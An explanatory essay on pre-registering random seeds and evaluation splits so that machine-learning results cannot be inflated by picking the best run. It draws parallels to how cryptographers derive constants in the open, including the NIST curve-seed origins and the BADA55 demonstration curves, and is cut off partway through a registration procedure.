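# Committing Random Seeds and Evaluation Splits in Advance to Prevent Selective Reporting

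## What seeds and splits are, and what picking the best run gains

Committing random seeds and evaluation splits in advance is a safeguard against selective reporting, the practice of publishing favourable runs or splits and leaving out the others. A machine learning developer who trains a model many times, or tries many ways of dividing the data into training and test sets, gets a spread of scores and can publish the best one. Under the safeguard, the developer fixes the sources of chance before any score exists, in a way that outsiders can check afterwards. The method comes from cryptography. Designers of encryption standards answered a similar suspicion about the constants in their algorithms by taking them from obvious public sources, such as the digits of pi, or by computing them from a published input.

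### Runs and seeds

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs the model on a small batch of examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with the next batch, often for many thousands of steps. The order of the examples is also random, and many models use dropout, which switches off a random subset of the model's units at each step.

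A computer makes these choices with a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed always yields the same sequence, although small differences in hardware and software can still make two training runs with the same seed diverge. Seeds 42 and 43 yield unrelated sequences, so they produce different trained models even when the code, data and settings are the same. A run is one complete execution of training or evaluation under one configuration and one set of seeds.

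A run can have several seeds because many programs use one for the starting weights and another for the data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tests their effects separately on a language model with 300 million weights, training five models for each case. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error measure that training minimises) was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Fixing one of the two seeds removes little of the variation, so a developer who wants to rule out picking the best run has to fix every seed.

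### Splits

Developers evaluate a model on examples that were not in its training data. They usually divide the data into three parts. They train the model on the training data, compare different settings on the validation data, and finally measure the chosen model on the test data to estimate how well it will do on new examples. An evaluation split is the rule or list that determines which items developers hold out for testing and which they may use for training.

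Keeping validation and test data separate matters because a score is no longer a fair estimate once someone has used it to choose a winner. The winner's score reflects both quality and luck on the particular items compared, and the luck does not carry over to other items.

### Hash functions and commitments

A hash function is a public function that turns any file into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The value for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the value for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a feasible way to make a file that produces a chosen value, or to find two different files that produce the same value, so the value can be used to identify the file.

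A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that binds its author to a document or dataset that the author may reveal later. Suppose a developer writes a plan that lists ten seeds and a test set, and publishes only the plan's hash in January. In June the developer publishes the plan along with the results. Anyone can then hash the plan and compare the result with the January hash. If the developer has changed even one digit, the two will differ. The hash also keeps the plan secret until June, provided that nobody can guess it. An outsider who knows that the file contains just one seed between 0 and 9,999 can find it by hashing all ten thousand possibilities, so cryptographers add a long random string to the document before hashing it and reveal the two together.

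A commitment does not reveal what its author did before making it. A developer could train a hundred runs in private and then commit to the seed of the best one.

A hash can also assign data to splits so that no person makes the choice. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured common evaluation mistakes on 2,047 tabular datasets, and used a hash of each dataset's name and source to assign it to one of two halves, one for forming hypotheses and the other for confirming them. Roth calls this internal validation rather than formal pre-registration because no outside body held the plan.

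### The arithmetic of the best run

Suppose a developer trains the same model n times and changes only the seed. The scores scatter around a mean in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s. Write Φ(x) for the chance that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the mean. The chance that all n runs stay below that level is Φ(x) multiplied by itself n times, or Φ(x)^n. For ten runs this falls to one half at x = 1.50, which means that the best of ten is as likely as not to beat the mean by one and a half standard deviations. Averaging over everything the best run might score gives the expected gain:

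expected best − mean = s × ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve itself. The integral comes to 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Most of the gain arrives early. Ten runs already buy 1.54s, and going from a hundred runs to a thousand adds only another 0.73s, so a developer needs no great computing budget to profit from selection.

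In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) tested whether eleven published methods for differentially private training perform as reported. Such training adds noise to every weight update so that the finished model reveals little about any one training example. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise and stronger protection. As part of the study, the researchers trained one image classifier from scratch with 500 random seeds, with and without differential privacy, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

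Four years earlier, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (Picard, 2021) tested 10,000 seeds on the same collection with a small network that took 30 seconds to train. Picard also did 500 longer runs and tested 50 seeds for each of three pretrained models on the much larger ImageNet collection. The table shows the formula alongside the results (accuracies in per cent, gains in percentage points).

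| Study | Setting | Runs | Mean | s | Predicted gain of best run | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and Bindschaedler | CIFAR-10, no privacy | 500 | 77.56 | 0.68 | 2.07 | 2.08 |
| Bao and Bindschaedler | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 500 | 66.56 | 0.93 | 2.82 | 2.05 |
| Bao and Bindschaedler | CIFAR-10, ε = 4 | 500 | 60.20 | 0.93 | 2.82 | 3.27 |
| Bao and Bindschaedler | CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | 500 | 42.45 | 0.81 | 2.46 | 3.24 |
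| Picard | CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Picard | CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Picard | ImageNet, ResNet50 | 50 | 75.48 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Picard | ImageNet, self-supervised ResNet50 | 50 | 75.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Picard | ImageNet, self-supervised transformer | 50 | 76.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Without privacy, the best of the 500 runs reached 79.64%, almost exactly what the formula predicts. In the private settings, the formula is off by up to 0.8 points in either direction. Real scores therefore don't follow a bell curve perfectly in the tails, and the formula gives only a rough estimate of the gain.

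Picard's worst seed reached 89.01% accuracy and the best reached 90.83%, a difference of 1.82 points. Picard remarked that computer-vision researchers commonly treat a difference of that size as significant, and even as an argument for publication at selective venues. Picard also acknowledged that the CIFAR-10 network was only about as accurate as the best of 2016, and that the ImageNet runs all started from the same pretrained weights, which probably understates the variation.

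Picard also observed that a researcher who adjusts a model, reruns it and keeps the higher-scoring version is sampling seeds, whether or not the adjustment had any effect. This observation has held up better than the numbers. A researcher can select runs this way without dishonest intent, and may not know it has happened.

Roth's tabular data confirm that the gain grows slowly with n. The measure is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For random forests, which build their decision trees partly at random, reporting the best seed raised AUC by an average of 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. Going from 10 seeds to 100 multiplied the gain by 1.6, which matches the formula. Logistic regression, whose training reaches the same answer from any seed, gained nothing. The absolute size of the gain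 is less certain than its growth, since the gain from the best of ten was 0.045 in another of Roth's experiments.

### A simulation of seed hacking

Researchers usually report a mean and standard deviation over three runs, sometimes with a significance test, rather than just the best score. Bao and Bindschaedler tested whether these practices catch a selected result. They took 500 runs of a pretrained image model that they had fine-tuned (trained further on narrower data) on CIFAR-10. They drew ten runs at random and assigned the best three to an imaginary "proposed method". For the "baseline", they used three random runs from the same 500. The two methods were identical, so every win for the proposed method was false.

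They judged each comparison in two ways. Under the standard-deviation rule, the proposed method wins if its mean minus its standard deviation exceeds the baseline's mean plus the baseline's standard deviation. The paired t-test pairs the runs and divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. The difference counts as significant if one at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time between equally good methods. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times for each privacy setting.

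| False wins in 1,000 | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard-deviation rule | 345 | 357 | 382 | 397 | 402 |
| Paired t-test | 141 | 153 | 174 | 186 | 191 |

With honestly drawn seeds, Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 false alarms in 1,000 comparisons, because the t-test's threshold is 5%. Strictly, only half of those would favour the proposed method. The standard-deviation rule has no fixed error rate, but for normally distributed scores and three runs a side, the rate is roughly 40 to 70 in 1,000, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. Either way, discarding seven runs out of ten produces several times as many false wins.

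Picking the best three of ten runs exaggerates a result in two ways. On average, those three lie 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, and they also lie close together, which shrinks the standard deviation that both tests use to judge the difference. The t-test is more resistant to this selection, mainly because with only three pairs it requires the average difference to exceed 4.3 times its estimated standard error.

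Bao and Bindschaedler connect the higher counts under strong privacy with the extra randomness of private training, but the size of that randomness cannot be the whole explanation. Both tests compare a gap with a spread, so a distribution ten times as wide with the same shape would give the same counts. The shape matters more, because the non-private scores cluster just below a ceiling, with a mean of 98.32% and a maximum of 98.33%, and the top three of ten can hardly stand out. A wider spread does increase the size of the false improvement, which is about 0.02 points without privacy and 0.25 at ε = 0.5.

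### How much language models vary

The gains above scale with s, so the practical danger depends on how much seeds change the scores of current models. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, this effect differs greatly between fine-tuning and pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from general text.

Fine-tuning results can vary widely between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught large open models to reason in Greek and spent weeks comparing training corpora and recipes on single runs. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or recipe effect they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, in this case 4.4 points with a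 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The scores also look more like the result of an occasional collapse than a bell curve. If so, picking the best run gains little over a typical good run, but it hides that perhaps one run in three fails.

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve a small language model by training it further. Its reported standard deviations over three seeds are mostly between one and three points, with a high of 6.9 on programming tasks. With a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs would score about three points above the average run.

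Seeds can even reverse a finding. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied models that train on their own answers, and divided the number of problems a model could no longer solve by the number it newly solved. For one method, this ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 depending on the seed, so the seed determined whether the model solved more or fewer problems after training.

Pretraining results usually vary less across seeds. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled runs from ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and found that accuracy was largely consistent across seeds. Two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in loss during training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three seeds of a model with three billion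 weights, whose average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. Training first on artificial bracket sequences raised these scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. With a spread this small, picking the best of ten seeds would add about 0.4 points, far too little to explain those gains.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model scored very differently on many benchmarks, even with the data order fixed. Scores on a few, such as the HellaSwag sentence-completion test, stayed relatively steady. The spread across seeds therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model, and a developer can't know it without measuring it for their own case.

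Models with equal scores can still differ. In the runs of van der Wal and colleagues, models that were identical except for their seed agreed only moderately on individual answers. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a tiny language model six times, and each time it learned the same retrieval task with different internal components.

### Whether a lucky seed is a better model

A high score on a test set can mean that the model is better, or that the set happened to contain few of the items it gets wrong. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) separated these two explanations by training one CIFAR-10 configuration 60,000 times. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds scored above 95%. Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second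 by only 0.02 points, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

The explanation is statistical. Give each test image i its own probability p_i that a run misclassifies it. If errors on different images are independent, the variance of the score on n images is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i), divided by n². This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. Nearly all the variation between seeds was noise from a finite test set. Roth's results fit this account: the gain from the best of ten seeds was 0.137 AUC on datasets cut to 50 rows and 0.059 at 2,000 rows, but only 0.007 at 5,000. (The larger sizes come from a smaller group of datasets, which may account for part of the sudden drop.)

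Some differences between seeds are genuine, however. Jordan found them in short training and in fine-tuning BERT-Large, an older language model known for unstable fine-tuning. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) looks at a different property, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small disturbances cannot change the model's answer. On handwritten digits, models that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. Whether a seed's advantage carries over to new data therefore has to be measured in each case.

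### A claim about a model and a claim about a method

These exceptions give some support to the view that developers should tune the seed. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) argues that the seed is a hyperparameter, a setting like the learning rate that the developer chooses and training does not adjust. Developers tune other hyperparameters on validation data, so the paper argues that they should tune the seed too, because leaving it at an arbitrary value will make them underestimate what the architecture can do.

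Bethard considers three uses of seeds safe: choosing the best model on validation data, building an ensemble of models that vote, and measuring how sensitive a model is to its seed. The two uses Bethard considers risky are fixing a single seed for replicability and comparing architectures by the spread of scores from varying only the seed. The second is risky because the seed is only one of many settings, so the resulting models are a narrow, biased sample of what each architecture can produce. Of 85 computational-linguistics papers from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned seeds, Bethard judged that 48 used them in risky ways, 24 of each type.

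Bethard considers it good practice to try many seeds and keep the best, while Bao and Bindschaedler consider it seed hacking. Both views can be right because they concern different claims.

A developer can soundly claim that a released model classifies a certain share of new images correctly, no matter how many other models they trained. They can train a hundred, keep the one with the highest validation score and measure it once on test data that played no part in the choice. The resulting figure is an unbiased estimate of the released model's accuracy. Jordan's results suggest that the search is worth the computation for BERT-Large but hardly for standard CIFAR-10 training, though the claim is sound in both cases. Bao and Bindschaedler accept picking the best run in ordinary training. They reject it in private training, because the noise added to protect people's data does so only if nobody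 has chosen it.

A claim that one training method beats another is about the results other people will get with their own seeds, so the relevant quantity is the distribution of scores over seeds. With the non-private CIFAR-10 figures above, a developer who runs a useless modification ten times and reports the best test score can expect 78.6%. A single run of the unmodified method has an expected score of 77.6%, so picking the best run accounts for the entire one-point gain.

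Choosing the best run on validation data removes the part of that gain that comes from test-set luck. The comparison is still unfair if some seeds produce models that are actually better, because the proposed method has had ten chances at a good model and the baseline has had one. Giving both methods the same number of attempts would fix this, provided the paper states the number, because the claim is then about the method together with its search. If the numbers differ, the bias returns. When runs are ranked by test score, a method with a hundred seeds has an advantage of 0.97s over one with ten, even if both report their maximum.

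Bethard's objection to comparisons that vary only the seed still applies to how far their results generalize. Ten seeds at one learning rate support a conclusion about the method at that learning rate, and a broader conclusion needs runs that vary the other settings too.

Someone who makes a claim about a method should fix the full list of seeds beforehand and report the run for every seed. A developer who makes a claim about a released model can try any seeds, but has to fix the test data before choosing the model. Otherwise, picking the best of many splits, or the best of many unpublished variants on a public leaderboard, yields the same kind of gain as picking the best of many seeds.

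## How cryptographers derive constants in the open, and how the method was gamed

A study's author could have picked its random seeds for the results they gave, and a reader who sees only "seed 3407" can't tell whether that happened. Cryptographers have argued about the same problem with constants since the 1970s. They have tried several remedies, and others have publicly shown how to get around some of them.

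### Why a hidden choice of constant matters

Most encryption algorithms contain constants with no obvious right value, such as the tables of numbers that scramble the data. The US government published the Data Encryption Standard in 1975 without explaining the numbers in its tables, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. The numbers turned out to protect the cipher against an attack that was secret at the time.

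In 2006 the US standards institute NIST recommended a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Critics pointed out in 2007 that whoever supplied its constants could have chosen them to make future outputs predictable from a sample of past ones. Memos that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) had done this. Users of both algorithms had seen only unexplained numbers, so they could not tell which choice was helpful and which was harmful.

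The longest dispute concerns elliptic curves. In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of whole-number pairs (x, y) for which the two sides of an equation such as y² = x³ − 3x + b leave the same remainder when divided by a large prime p. A user starts from a standard point on the curve, adds it to itself a secret number of times under a special addition rule, and publishes the resulting point. On a good curve, nobody knows a feasible way to work out the secret number from the published point. Millions of users share a few standard curves, so one party's choice of b affects everyone who uses that curve.

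Suppose the chooser secretly knows how to break a fraction ε of the curves that everyone else considers safe. A curve picked at random is breakable with probability ε. If the chooser can pick from N curves, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) gives the probability that at least one is breakable as 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is close to Nε when Nε is small. If one curve in a million is weak, the chooser has a 0.1% chance of finding a breakable curve among a thousand candidates, 63% among a million and 95% among three million. The same calculation applies to reporting the best of N runs.

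### Nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers

A nothing-up-my-sleeve number is a constant taken from an obvious public source, to show that nobody chose it for a hidden property. The name comes from magicians, who hold their sleeves open before a trick. The designer of the Blowfish cipher filled its starting tables with the binary digits of the fractional part of π. These digits look random, which is what the cipher needs, and the designer had no influence over them. The MD5 hash function similarly uses the sines of the integers from 1 to 64.

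Constants taken from the digits of π are suspect if they start at an arbitrary position far into the expansion. If a designer announces constants that begin at place 1,437,206, anyone can still check the digits, but the designer may have tried every earlier starting place first. Suppose one set of constants in a million has a secret weakness. The chance that the first digits of π have it is one in a million, but the chance that at least one of the first million starting places gives a weak set is roughly 63%.

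The number of alternatives therefore matters more than the fame of the source. Cryptographers count the alternatives in bits: a designer with k acceptable derivations has log₂(k) bits of freedom, so a million starting places are about 20 bits. Bits from independent choices add up, so a designer who can pick any of 16 starting places (4 bits) and any of 8 hash functions (3 bits) has 7 bits, or 128 combinations. With n bits of freedom, a designer can expect to find about one candidate with a property that occurs once in 2ⁿ candidates.

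### The "verifiably random" procedure

Standards bodies took a different approach for elliptic curves in the late 1990s. With each curve, they published an arbitrary number, which the standards call a seed, and they computed the curve from it with a hash function. This seed feeds a hash function rather than a pseudorandom generator, but it is much like a training seed because everything that follows depends on it. The standards describe the resulting curves as verifiably random.

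Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, set out the procedure for the NIST curves. For a 256-bit prime p, a designer works as follows:

1. Take a 160-bit seed s.
2. Apply SHA-1, an older hash function with 160-bit outputs, to s and to s + 1. Join the two outputs and keep the last 255 bits. Read as a number, these bits are c.
3. Look for a number b such that b²c and −27 leave the same remainder after division by p. About half of all seeds have no solution, and the designer discards them.
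4. Test the curve y² = x³ − 3x + b for known weaknesses. If it fails, go back to step 1 with a new seed.
5. Publish s together with b.

The main test in step 4 counts the points on the curve, because the known attacks get much easier when this count has only small factors. The NIST curves over prime fields have a prime number of points. Other tests exclude rare special cases, such as curves with exactly p points.

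In a small example with p = 23, −27 leaves the remainder 19. Suppose three seeds hash in turn to c = 3, c = 5 and c = 10. With c = 3, b² would have to leave the remainder 14, which no square does. With c = 5, b² is 13, so b is 6 or 17. The two resulting curves have 30 and 18 points. Neither number is prime, so the designer rejects both curves. With c = 10, b² is 18, so b can be 8. The curve y² = x³ − 3x + 8 has 31 points, which is prime, so the designer accepts it.

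At the sizes used in practice, the search takes longer. Bernstein and colleagues counted the points on a million curves over the 224-bit NIST prime and found that 0.37% of them, about one in 270, had a prime number of points. Since half the seeds fail before the points are counted, a designer needs around 540 seeds for each usable curve.

A verifier does less work and needs only ordinary mathematical software. Given s, b and p, the verifier repeats the hashing to get c, checks that b²c equals −27 modulo p, and runs the tests for weak curves.

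### What the check proves

If the check succeeds, b came from s. This rules out one kind of cheating, where a designer starts with a particular weak curve and works backwards to a seed for it. Doing so would require inverting the hash function.

The check does not show where s came from. The BADA55 Research Team, the name Bernstein and colleagues use for their curve experiments, stresses that the check confirms only a hash computation. A curve would pass even if its designer had used no randomness. The check also does not show how many seeds the designer tried. Most seeds give unusable curves, so the designer has to reject some, and an outsider has no record of whether the designer also rejected good curves while looking for a special one.

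Some standards contained much stronger claims. The company Certicom wrote in its 2010 curve standard that "no trapdoors can have been placed in the parameters during their generation". That would follow if the designer had only one seed to work with, but it doesn't follow when the designer can choose the seed freely.

### Where the NIST seeds came from

NIST published its curves in 2000. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation. The seed for P-256, the 256-bit curve, is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90, and the standard gave no reason for choosing that value.

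The cryptographer Michael Scott had objected in 1999, before NIST's publication, asking, "Do they want to be distrusted?" He argued that if the agency knew of a weakness in one curve in a million, it could try a million seeds until one produced a weak curve, and that curve would still pass the published check.

For years the best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had hashed a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the sentence. A team at Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026 with a different answer, which its AI model Claude had helped to find. Valsorda confirmed the solution by rewriting the algorithm independently, and describes it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

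The seeds came from drand48, a standard pseudorandom generator on Unix systems, and not from a sentence. The generator's starting value was the time on the computer's clock, in whole seconds. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator, tried them as a curve seed, and moved on to the next 20 if the curve failed.

| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Position of the published seed | Usable seeds skipped before it |
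|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

The program went through 21 usable seeds, counting those for some related curves from the same period, and the designers published 10. Valsorda found no good explanation for the gaps in the last column, but suggests that a bug or an extra draw from the generator might account for them.

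The discovery limits how much choice the NSA had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, which gives 25.9 bits of choice. Valsorda allows for the skipped seeds by assuming the agency could choose among the first 16 candidates at each clock reading, which adds 4 bits, for a total of about 30 bits. This rules out a hypothetical attack that Bernstein and Lange described in 2017, which would have needed 70 bits of freedom to reach a very small class of weak curves.

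Arithmetic alone doesn't rule out Scott's scenario. Thirty bits allow about a billion tries, so a chooser could have found around a thousand curves with a weakness that affects one curve in a million. Valsorda cites a separate argument against the scenario by the cryptographers Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who consider such a weakness unlikely to have escaped public research for so long, now more than 25 years.

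The result is reassuring because the clock was a poor source of randomness by cryptographic standards. Had the NSA used a high-quality random source, nobody could have explained the seeds or narrowed down how much freedom the agency had in choosing them. Even so, the explanation came 29 years late and took a search to find, when the agency could have given it in one line in 1997.

### Curves with a planted pattern

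Scott's objection was a thought experiment, which Bernstein and colleagues carried out in a paper written tongue in cheek as a manual for the attacker. They had no secret weakness to plant, so they substituted a visible pattern by requiring the coefficient b to begin with the hexadecimal digits BADA55EC. Each hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so a random coefficient begins with these eight digits once in 16⁸, or 2³², cases.

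They replaced SHA-1 with Keccak, the winner of a public competition for a new hash standard, and set b equal to the hash of the seed. Both changes are easy to defend as improvements, but they also make the search much faster, because a graphics processor can compute the hash and check the pattern without any number theory.

The team's 41 graphics cards each computed 170 million hashes per second. Together they tried about 7 billion seeds a second and found the pattern roughly every 0.6 seconds. The curve also had to pass an especially strict version of the public tests, which requires a prime number of points both on the curve and on a companion curve called its twist. About one curve in 2¹⁵ passes, so the search should take 2⁴⁷ hashes, or between five and six hours. The team found its 256-bit curve within seven hours. It also produced similar curves for the 224-bit and 384-bit NIST primes.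 Anyone who checks these curves against their published seeds will find that the hashes match.

The experiment shows what someone can do when they are free to choose the seed. It does not test whether anyone has manipulated a real standard, and Bernstein and colleagues do not claim that anyone has.

### A million natural-looking derivations

One remedy is to take the seed from a mathematical constant. In its 2005 standard, the German consortium Brainpool criticised NIST's unexplained seeds and computed its own from the digits of e and π. It called the resulting curves verifiably pseudorandom.

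Bernstein and colleagues responded with their own curve and presented it as an improvement on Brainpool's. This type of curve leaves the coefficient a free instead of fixing it at −3. The seed for a is a 32-bit counter followed by digits of cos(1), a natural companion to the sin(1) in MD5. Flipping every bit of that seed gives the seed for b, and both seeds are hashed with SHA3-512. The counter starts at zero and increases until a curve passes all tests, which first happens at 184.

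Every step looks reasonable, but the coefficient a contains the digits BADA55. The chance that a given six-digit string appears somewhere in a number of 128 hexadecimal digits is 123/2²⁴, or about one in 136,000. The team had fixed the string in advance, listed the choices involved in such a derivation, and tried about 2²⁰ combinations on a computer cluster in a few hours. The options it programmed multiply as follows.

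| Free choice | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Natural constant: π, e, √2, cos(1) and 13 others, or their reciprocals | about 34 | 5.1 |
| Where to start reading its binary digits, and whether to round the last one | about 3 | 1.6 |
| Hash function | 10 | 3.3 |
| Size and position of the counter | 9 | 3.2 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 | 2.6 |
| Byte order | 2 | 1.0 |
| How to get the seed for one coefficient from the seed for the other | 8 | 3.0 |
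| All combinations | about 880,000 | 19.7 |

The team had about a million derivations to search for a pattern that occurs once in 136,000, so it could expect seven or eight successes. It found several and published one as though it had considered no others.

Johannes Merkle, who had worked on Brainpool's internet specifications, objected that π and e are by far the best-known constants and that cos(1) was "quite arbitrarily chosen". The team then used e to produce a second curve that also contained BADA55, as its page *New VPR curves* (2015) reports. Cos(1) is less obvious, as Merkle said, but requiring the most famous constant removes only about 5 of the 20 bits of freedom. The rest come from details such as byte order, which few readers would question.

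The first curve alone left the team open to a suspicion of selective reporting. They could have generated a handful of ordinary curves, noticed an amusing string in one and then claimed to have aimed for it. The second curve makes that very unlikely because it contains the same string, which by then was a target fixed in advance.

The number of derivations the public would accept is a matter of judgement. Bernstein and colleagues remark that compiling a complete list would require psychological experiments, and some of their options, such as the reciprocal of tan(2), would probably arouse suspicion. But cutting the list to a tenth would reduce the chooser's freedom by only 3.3 bits. They also estimate that varying choices they had kept fixed, such as the prime, would raise the number of derivations above 2³⁰.

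### A published procedure that nobody ran

The BADA55 Research Team noticed that the procedure published in the Brainpool standard produces the standard's 512-bit curve but none of its curves below 512 bits.

The error is in a small detail of how the search handles an unsuitable b. According to the standard, once a seed has given a suitable a, the next seed gives b, and if that b is unsuitable, the search for a starts again. The designers had instead kept a and tried further seeds until b was suitable. A few years later, after a reader of the drafts asked for a procedure, an internet specification described this second one, which does generate all the curves. The specification didn't mention the discrepancy.

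Bernstein and Lange had also found, in 2013, that the last 24 hexadecimal digits of a in the 256-bit curve are the same as the first 24 digits of b. Two independent random numbers would match this way once in 2⁹⁶ cases. The digits matched because the designers had accidentally hashed the same input at two places in the derivation.

Neither finding suggests sabotage. The derivation was complicated and contained mistakes. But these curves were promoted mainly on the grounds that anyone could check them, and the discrepancy went unreported for ten years, which suggests that nobody had tried. A written description is a weak safeguard for a derivation this complicated, whereas a short program that prints the published values would have exposed the error on the first day.

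### Rigid procedures

Another remedy is to give the designer fewer choices. Cryptographers call a procedure rigid if it leaves almost none. Perrin (2014), in *BADA55 elliptic curves*, a message to a mailing list on curve design, distinguishes four levels. At the lowest, the designer announces a curve. At the next, the designer hashes a freely chosen seed and can try as many seeds as computing power allows. A "somewhat rigid" procedure, such as Brainpool's, limits the number of tries to the number of plausible derivations. A "fully rigid" one drops the hash and takes, for example, the smallest coefficient b that passes the tests, over a prime that makes the arithmetic fast.

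Full rigidity still leaves a designer room to choose among curves. Bernstein and colleagues counted the choices a designer could justify in picking a "smallest" curve: four security levels, eight prime sizes, eight prime shapes, 24 combinations of curve shape and point-count rule, and several smaller choices. Multiplied together, these give 294,912 options. A rule that accepts only the fastest curve leaves fewer than 960.

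| How the designer fixes the curve | Acceptable outcomes | Bits of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of any 160-bit seed | limited by computing power | up to 160 |
| Hash of a seed from the clock, as NIST's curves turned out to be | about a billion | 30 |
| Hash of a natural constant | about a million | 20 |
| Smallest suitable coefficient | 294,912 | 18.2 |
| Fastest curve | fewer than 960 | under 9.9 |

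The lower rows are less certain than the third row because Bernstein and colleagues ran the million derivations from natural constants, but only calculated the counts for the smallest and fastest curves by multiplying the options. Bernstein also designed Curve25519, the curve that a speed rule favours. Still, he and his colleagues concede that they know of no proposal that leaves just one curve.

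In the same mailing-list discussion, Neves (2014) doubted that explanations are enough. A designer who gets an unwanted curve can add a requirement that excludes it, and efficiency makes a good excuse because it changes with the hardware. Neves argued that rigidity helps only if someone, preferably not the curve's author, defines the process in advance. Perrin replied that the remaining arbitrary choices come to "only a few bits".

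Limiting a designer to a few bits of freedom works well for curves. If a secret weakness affects one curve in a million, a designer with 4 bits can choose among 16 curves and has a 16 in a million chance of finding a weak one. The same limit is inadequate for training runs, where any above-average score helps the developer. Picking the best of 16 runs gives an expected gain of 1.77 standard deviations. A developer who can defend both "seed 0" and "seed 42" as the natural choice has one bit of freedom, and picking the better of those two runs gives more than a third of the expected gain from picking the best of ten.

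However, trying a new training seed takes far more computation than trying a new curve. The curve search went through 7 billion candidates a second, while each new seed requires a training run. Even Picard's 10,000 seeds amount to only 13.3 bits of freedom. A developer can therefore seldom use 20 bits but can easily use four, so the last few bits are the ones that matter, and rigid rules have never removed them.

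### Randomness from after the choice

The remaining remedy is to let the designer choose freely, but only before the random value that determines the constants exists. CryptoExperts, a French cryptography company, used this approach for its *Million Dollar Curve*, an alternative to P-256 and Curve25519. The randomness comes from national lottery draws held around the world in February 2016. Anyone can look up the winning numbers, and a designer would have had to rig many lotteries to control them.

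The designer has to publish the recipe before the lotteries are drawn. Suppose the complete recipe is published in January, including the lotteries, the dates, the order in which to join the numbers and the hash function, and the draws take place in February. The designer may have considered a million recipes first, some using cos(1) and others reversing the byte order. This does no harm, because nobody can tell in January which recipe will lead to a favourable result in February. Freedom to choose among recipes helps only a designer who can compute the result of each one before choosing.

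A designer who settles the recipe in March, after the draws, regains all the freedom to influence the result. With ten lotteries, the order of joining their results alone allows 3,628,800 possibilities, or 21.8 bits, more than the team needed for its cos(1) curve. The lottery numbers would still be random and public, so outsiders need proof of when the designer fixed the recipe as well as a record of the draws. Randomness beacons, public services that publish fresh random values on a schedule, can replace the lotteries.

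## Registering a plan before the randomness exists

The lottery scheme only works if outsiders can confirm that the recipe came before the draw. A developer who wants to fix training seeds or an evaluation split has the same need, and can meet it by working in this order:

1. Write the complete plan, S. It specifies the code, the data, the number of runs and the exact rule for turning a random value into seeds. It also names one future output of a randomness beacon, such as the value that NIST will publish at noon UTC next Tuesday.
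2. Compute the hash of S and publish it.
3. Have an independent party record the time at which the hash existed.
4. Wait for the beacon to publish the named output, R.
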